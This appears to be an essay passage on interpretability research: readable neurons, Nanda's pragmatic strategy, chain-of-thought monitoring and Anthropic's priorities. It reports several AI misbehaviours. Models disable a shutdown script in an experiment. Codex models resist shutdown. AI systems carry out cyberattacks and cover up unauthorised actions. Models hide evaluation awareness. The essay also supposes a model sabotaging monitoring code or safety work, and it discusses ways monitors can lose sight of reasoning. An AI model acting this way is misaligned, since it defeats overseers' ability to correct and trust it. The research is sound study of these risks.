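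In the comments under *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, one reader challenged the first premise by suggesting that people who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part, leaving out any deception in the remaining 0.1%. Another commenter agreed in principle but knew of no explanation that accounted for more than 20–50% of even the tiny parts of a model it covered. In a further reply, someone doubted that 99.9% would be enough, because many pieces that make sense individually might combine into something nobody foresaw.

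Nanda told 80,000 Hours that ambitious researchers might have "some epic new research results" within a year that made him look wrong, and that he would welcome this. Thirteen months after the episode came out, the interpretability company Goodfire published a serious candidate for such a result.

Researchers had largely given up on interpreting individual neurons because so many seemed to have several unrelated meanings. Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, argues that they misread the evidence. He retrained InceptionV1, an early image network, with modern improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer had been easy to interpret, whereas 99–100% were in the new version. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the famous neuron that responded to both cats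 and cars was detecting a V shape they have in common.

Cammarata also thinks that many apparently unrelated meanings develop from one another. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he treated each neuron's positive and negative values as separate "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

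His colleagues followed with a more technical study. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, worked with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only some of its many sub-networks on each token. They tested three things:

- **Sparsity.** They set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen sub-networks to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.
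- **Roles.** They traced what drives each neuron and what later neurons do with its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the others.
- **Descriptions.** AI agents ran experiments and described each neuron in words. From a description alone, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also switched neurons off and substituted values guessed from the descriptions, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage for strong activations.

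The agents could even write text that activated a neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is a demanding check, since they wouldn't know what to write from a vague or mistaken description.

Researchers outside Goodfire have found supporting evidence. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons contribute as well as what activates them, because each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed direction to the model's activations. One neuron adds "John" in two seemingly unrelated contexts: text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related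 concepts, so people could still read the fact.

### Whether readable neurons would be enough

These results weaken Nanda's second premise. If they hold up, researchers can explain far more of a model than seemed possible when he gave the interview, without training a second network to translate it. The results may still not satisfy his first premise.

Even a small percentage of a large model is a lot. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, and 2–4% of those is 40,000 to 80,000. Cammarata warns against treating his percentages as precise, since they depend on how weak an activation has to be before he stops counting it.

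The 2.9% rise in loss is reassuring about ordinary text, but it is an average, which a rare behaviour would hardly change. If the average loss is 2, a 2.9% rise adds 0.058. If the discarded activations are crucial on one token in 100,000, and removing them raises the loss there by 10, the average rises by just 0.0001. Tigges and colleagues found that the model depends most on its strongest activations, so anything as important as a plan to deceive may well be among those they kept, but the loss figure can't confirm this.

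testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the Goodfire research but points out that one of the original reasons for interpretability was to anticipate novel behaviour in unexpected situations. A description that predicts a neuron well on familiar text may miss what it does in a situation nobody has tried.

The number of neurons needed to fully explain one token also grows with the model, even if every neuron is readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

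Nanda said in the interview that even a complete list of a model's concepts wouldn't settle whether deception has a concept of its own or emerges from many simple heuristics. A list of neurons has the same limitation. Someone could describe each neuron correctly and still not recognise that together they make the model mislead a user, just as someone can understand every line of a long program and miss what the program does.

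This may explain why estimates of progress differ so much. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote in response to Cammarata's essay that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Both responded before Goodfire published its November study, which addresses some of Potts's criticism. Hilton's figure is hard to compare with Cammarata's 90%, because describing what a neuron does is much easier than explaining how the whole model works.

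Readable neurons are already useful for the more modest goal of partial detection. Shone and Dunlap found that these neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Whether interpretability can keep up

Wiblin also objected that AI may soon speed up AI research so much that a very different model appears every few months. Interpretability researchers would then understand last year's models while companies deployed new ones, and the old results might give a false sense of security.

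Nanda agrees that such rapid progress would be dangerous, but he doesn't think it would hurt interpretability more than other safety research. He expects some findings to last, such as the link between concepts and directions, but others may not. He wouldn't be surprised if models that produce long chains of thought represented deception differently from ordinary language models, so researchers would have to retest their methods on each generation of models.

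His main reply is that interpretability is itself AI research, so the same AI systems can speed it up. In mid-2025 he suspected that interpretability was already benefiting more than frontier capabilities work, because coding assistants were better at building prototypes than at working in the huge shared codebases that companies use to train models. The latest group of junior researchers he supervised was also notably more productive than earlier ones.

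Interpretability also needs relatively little computing power, because researchers can study a model that someone else has already trained. Sparse autoencoders are an exception and require a lot of computing power, though researchers can reuse them. Nanda expects this advantage to matter more as AI makes thinking and coding abundant, since computing power will then be the scarce resource.

Goodfire's study supports this reply. Its agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote the descriptions, which would take people far too long to do for a whole model. Shone and Dunlap found that further training reuses functions that neurons had already learned, so some descriptions may remain accurate after a model is updated. A wholly new model would need new descriptions, and testingthewaters notes that outsiders don't know whether Goodfire's techniques would apply to companies' unpublished architectures.

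But automation works best when people can check the results without trusting the system that produced them. They can test a description of a neuron by how well it predicts the neuron's activity. They can't test a report that a model isn't deceptive in the same way because, as Smith, Chughtai and Nanda said, there are no confirmed cases to check it against. Nanda worries that misaligned automated researchers might sabotage safety work, and thinks the risk is greater where results depend more on judgement. He puts interpretability somewhere in the middle of that range. If people could trust the first generation of automated researchers, those systems might help them check the next, though he said he doesn't know whether this would work.

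Nanda is least sure what would happen if vast numbers of capable AI researchers worked on interpretability. They could, for instance, inspect every item on a sparse autoencoder's list in detail. One commenter on his post imagined that they could also learn how a model produces its intelligence, then build a new model entirely from parts they understood. That would meet the first premise directly, because the new model would have no unexplained parts where deception could be hidden. Nanda would probably use such researchers to oversee and control AI systems before assigning them to interpretability.

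## Pragmatic interpretability and the objections to it

Researchers who don't expect to understand a whole model still have to choose what to study and judge their progress. Nanda describes three kinds of interpretability work. Applied interpretability aims to do a job that people need done now, such as monitoring a product for misuse. Model biology investigates why a model behaves as it does. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he wants it to examine worrying behaviour and "tell us, should we be concerned or not". Ambitious reverse engineering aims to recover nearly all of the algorithms inside a network.

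Pragmatic interpretability, as Nanda's team practises it, borrows from applied interpretability and model biology. It also allows reverse engineering if the results let people do something useful. Nanda and seven colleagues set out the approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They include research that uses only prompts, and research that uses activations to control a model without trying to understand it. They concede that this is no longer strictly mechanistic interpretability, and they don't much care what people call it.

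### Choosing a problem and a method

The team had learned not to trust its own sense of progress. In early 2024 it was building sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that reconstructed activations more and more accurately, but nobody knew how accurate they had to be to be useful. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the strategy came out, Nanda said he didn't think he had learned much in those six months. He learned more once the team began asking what it could do with SAEs.

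Under the new strategy, a focused project goes like this:

1. Choose a larger goal that would help the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The team calls the goal a "North Star".
2. Find a proxy task, an objective task on today's models whose result shows progress toward that goal.
3. Try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the chain of thought, steering or training a probe.
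4. Develop something more complicated only if those fail.

Success on a proxy task should make researchers believe that they are closer to the larger goal. If it wouldn't, they need a different task. Even a well-chosen one can mislead them, as some of the team's own examples show:

| Larger goal | Proxy task | How success could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Stop future models behaving differently in tests | Suppress evaluation awareness in a current model | The steering may also disturb concepts linked to misbehaviour |
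| Find hidden goals in future models | Find a goal that other researchers have trained into a model | The training data may contain clues that a real case would lack |
| Detect deception in future models | Catch a model lying about having faked a test | The detector may notice only open admissions, such as "I should lie now" |

One project that Nanda's team supervised addressed a common problem in training, where every example contains a misleading cue that nobody can remove. For instance, a capable model might notice hints that it is in training and learn to behave well only when it sees them. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang tried to prevent a model from learning such a cue without changing the data. Several of their ideas failed, but removing the directions for the unwanted concepts from the model's activations worked.

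Other projects start from curiosity. For these, the team advises researchers to begin with something likely to matter, such as bad behaviour in a real product, and to set a time limit, which the team itself aims to keep to two weeks. After that, they should look for a proxy task that tests what they think they have found. If they don't have one, they should extend the deadline no more than once.

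Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin worked in this way when they compared a reasoning model with the ordinary model it was built from. The two models' predictions differed most at the start of sentences such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to check its work. If the researchers supplied the "Wait", the ordinary model could carry on fairly well. Perhaps the extra training had mainly taught the model when to backtrack, rather than how. To test this, they had the ordinary model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to decide when to steer the ordinary model into backtracking. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. This was a proxy task for understanding because it tested a prediction from the explanation that could have failed.

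### Why Gemini resisted shutdown

Nanda's team followed its own advice when it investigated models that had disabled a shutdown script. In that experiment, a model works through maths problems at a command line, running a command to fetch each new one. It is then told that it will be shut down the next time it runs the command, before it has finished the set. But the model can disable the script that carries out the shutdown. Models sometimes did so, even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

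Conflicting instructions explained this behaviour, which looks like the self-preservation that safety researchers have long feared. The team began by reading Gemini 2.5 Pro's chain of thought, since methods that use activations take a lot of compute on such a large model. They found that Gemini had been told both to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown. It couldn't do both, and it sometimes put the maths first. When the researchers added that the shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini complied every time, and they ended the investigation.

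Gemini's chain of thought suggested that it was confused about its priorities. A model's written reasoning may be inaccurate, but changing the prompt provided a separate test of this explanation. A clearer instruction solved the problem, whereas it should have made little difference if Gemini had been determined to keep running.

A weak preference for staying on that gives way to a clear order would also produce this result. Perfect compliance in a limited number of runs can't prove that a model never resists either, since a model that resists 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of never resisting in 100 runs. The finding also may not apply to other models. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted even after the clarification. Nanda's team couldn't examine those models, but speculated that they might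 treat the script as another coding puzzle.

Confusion is easier to fix than a drive to survive, but it can still cause harm. Gemini disabled a shutdown that people had asked it to allow, and real users often give conflicting instructions too. In his talk, Nanda imagined a more serious case where a model puts a major security flaw into important monitoring code. The model might only be confused, and he doubts anyone would respond properly without a rigorous account of what happened and why.

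### How much written reasoning reveals

A chain of thought is most informative when the model can't solve the problem without it. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model can take eight steps of reasoning internally before it has to write something down. To solve a problem that needs 30 steps, one after another, it must write at least three intermediate results before the answer, and a monitor can read them. If the problem needs only five steps, the model doesn't have to write any. It may still produce an explanation, but it could have reached the answer in some other way.

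As models improve, more problems become easy in this sense:

| Steps the model can take internally | Intermediate results it must write for a 30-step problem |
|---|---|
| 8 | 3 |
| 15 | 1 |
| 30 | 0 |

Real models have no such exact limit, but the same logic applies to harmful behaviour. Planning a long, complicated sabotage may require a lot of written reasoning, while telling a user what he wants to hear probably doesn't.

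In July 2025, Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he wanted companies to see chain-of-thought monitoring as a realistic option for problems such as deception, which he didn't expect them to fix just by adding training examples. His team has warned that the method is fragile because companies could accidentally break it by changing how they train models.

By the end of 2026 there were signs that models' written reasoning was becoming less useful for understanding their behaviour. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These reports only compare models, so written reasoning may still be useful, but a method that explained Gemini's behaviour in 2025 may not work as well on its successors.

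One commenter on the strategy raised a similar worry that some simple methods may outperform others today only because current models are unsophisticated. The commenter suggested comparing methods on models deliberately trained to have the awkward features expected of future ones. One of the strategy's authors replied in support of building such a model to test one specific thing, but preferred a real example of the problem when one exists. A team that always uses the simplest method that works will at least notice when it stops working, if the team keeps testing it on new models.

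### Safety work that makes models more useful

Nanda usually disagrees with people in AI safety who criticise research for making models more capable, and so potentially more dangerous. He told 80,000 Hours that safety research aims to produce models that do what people want, and that such models are also better products. A coding assistant that fakes its test results, for example, is dishonest and less valuable to a customer. He would be more inclined to criticise safety research that has no path to being useful, although he makes an exception for work such as evaluations, which help in a different way.

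His test is whether research "differentially" advances safety, meaning it helps safety more than it helps general capabilities. Research that advances both a lot could be excellent.

Wiblin objected that if a technique makes a product better, the company will presumably develop it anyway, so a safety researcher adds little. Nanda answered that companies do fix problems once they become pressing, but in a hurry, and usually by adding more training examples. He said they have less time for methods that are unproven or need years of preparation. He used to assume that companies were like efficient markets, where somebody would already have taken any good opportunity. After working at a company, he thinks this is badly wrong, because few people have the job of looking across the whole company for things nobody is doing.

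He has also found it helps to start with problems other teams already care about. Building a monitor to catch ordinary misuse gives engineers experience and working infrastructure, and it is much easier to persuade them to add a safety check to an existing system than to build a new one.

The test can be hard to apply because it depends on predicting how other people will use the research. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, says he is confused about whether much of the field's work does more good than harm. His examples include evaluations and the training of models on human ratings, which makes the models both better behaved and easier to sell.

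Nanda also plans for uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. He won't give his own forecast in public because he thinks people give too much weight to prominent researchers' forecasts, and being good at interpretability doesn't make him good at forecasting. He thinks AGI could plausibly arrive very soon, in 10 to 20 years, or much later, so he wants the safety community to divide its work across these scenarios. Much of the work should prepare for AGI arriving soon, partly because a lot of it would also be useful if AGI came later. Some should aim for results more than six months away, and some for results more than five years away. He also warns against anything that would destroy the community's credibility if AGI took longer than five years.

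The December strategy focuses more on the near term. Nanda's team wants its research to be useful within about ten years, and especially values work that would help if AGI came in two to five. The team argues that short feedback loops would be worth having even if AGI were 20 years away, because long projects can generally be divided into shorter steps.

### Whether pragmatism drives out science

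Ngo objected to this way of thinking in the comments under the strategy. He expects that people who plan around impact, comparative advantage and a ten-year payoff will make fewer important discoveries, because these often come from open-ended curiosity. He pointed out that before Newton and Darwin had their theories, they could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world.

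The strategy's authors expected this objection and say it might be correct. They disagree about how much undirected research the field needs. They think some people should do it, but suspect that too many already do, because it is what researchers enjoy most. They describe the two-week limit as a point at which to check progress. A researcher can then consciously decide to carry on or to try a new approach to the same hard problem.

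Some evidence supports Ngo. Lindsey's group at Anthropic began its work on steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 against evaluation awareness by wondering what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. In another project, researchers led by Christina Lu spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is before they found a direction for it. Lindsey uses objective tasks to check a finding at the end, but doesn't find them particularly helpful along the way. Nanda's team replies that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement and is among the first to look inside new frontier models, where there are plenty of discoveries to make. Cammarata's work on neurons is perhaps a better example for Ngo, since Cammarata returned to a question that most researchers had given up on.

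Stories of great scientists such as Newton are weaker evidence, because they leave out the people whose curiosity led nowhere. Another commenter noted that open-ended curiosity had helped create dangerous AI.

Rohin Shah, a colleague of Nanda's at DeepMind, answered Ngo that most progress is incremental, and that a series of partial measures could greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe. Ngo thinks engineering of this kind depends on luck and can easily do harm. He prefers research that would let people know in advance that it had worked, though he doesn't think everyone will die without a deep theory of intelligence. Shah accepts that any single approach might backfire, but expects the approaches together to reduce risk substantially. They therefore disagree mostly about how far to trust partial measures, and much less about interpretability.

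Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thanked Nanda for changing course openly but called the disappointing outcome "entirely foreseeable". Hendrycks had left interpretability out of a list of important safety problems years earlier, and he blames its popularity partly on a culture of "genius worship" around Chris Olah.

Nanda always regarded full understanding as a long shot, and correctly predicting that a long shot will fail doesn't show that nobody should have tried. Hendrycks has a better case against the amount of effort spent on full understanding, since Nanda's own team decided that SAEs weren't useful enough to justify the field's level of investment. But Goodfire's results from late 2026 make it less clear that ambitious interpretability has failed.

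Critics have also described the pragmatic approach as a trap. Interpretability researchers do the extra work of examining a model's internals, but then have to compete with black-box methods that skip it. If the field keeps only the methods that win this competition, it may drop some that help people understand models but don't improve a score.

The readable neurons studied by Shone and Dunlap show how this could happen. A team that judged them only on detecting harmful text, where trained classifiers usually did better, would abandon a tool that had helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Nanda's team would reply that finding hidden behaviours is itself a good proxy task, and so is any prediction that tests an explanation. This answers much of the objection, but only if researchers choose such tasks, and it's easier to measure a detector's accuracy than to decide how much an explanation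 has taught them.

A newer tool divides opinion for the same reason. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in ordinary words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. As with an SAE, training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't require the descriptions to be true. The descriptions were still useful in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, where they revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. The researchers checked these findings by other methods. AI agents with the tool also did better than agents without it at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

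A description of an activation can include things the activation doesn't contain, and researchers can't trace each part of the description back to its source. Someone who wants to know how a model works could fairly call this a failure, but auditors could reasonably use such descriptions to find leads, as long as they confirm each one independently.

### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic built and uses this tool, and its interpretability team has moved in a similar direction to Nanda's. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that over the past year the team had shifted substantially towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now focuses on detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't write down and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

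One of his reasons is the decline of written reasoning, which makes monitors that read activations more urgent. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have already carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which details of the situation influenced its decision. Nanda's imagined security flaw would raise similar questions. Lindsey also wants to predict how training will affect a model's alignment before problems appear.

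Anthropic's team still does basic science, studying how models think and how they generalise, or apply what they learned in training to new situations. Its older programme tried to break the whole network into components and explain how they interact. The team has also added research that describes a model's thinking at other levels of detail.

Two leading teams made similar choices, which is some evidence for pragmatism, though they didn't decide in isolation, since Lindsey commented on a draft of the DeepMind strategy. The teams also differ in emphasis. Nanda's team was disappointed by ambitious reverse engineering and pleasantly surprised by how much it could learn from prompts and written reasoning. Lindsey expects those black-box methods to become less reliable. If he is right, the simplest method that works will more often involve examining the model's internals.
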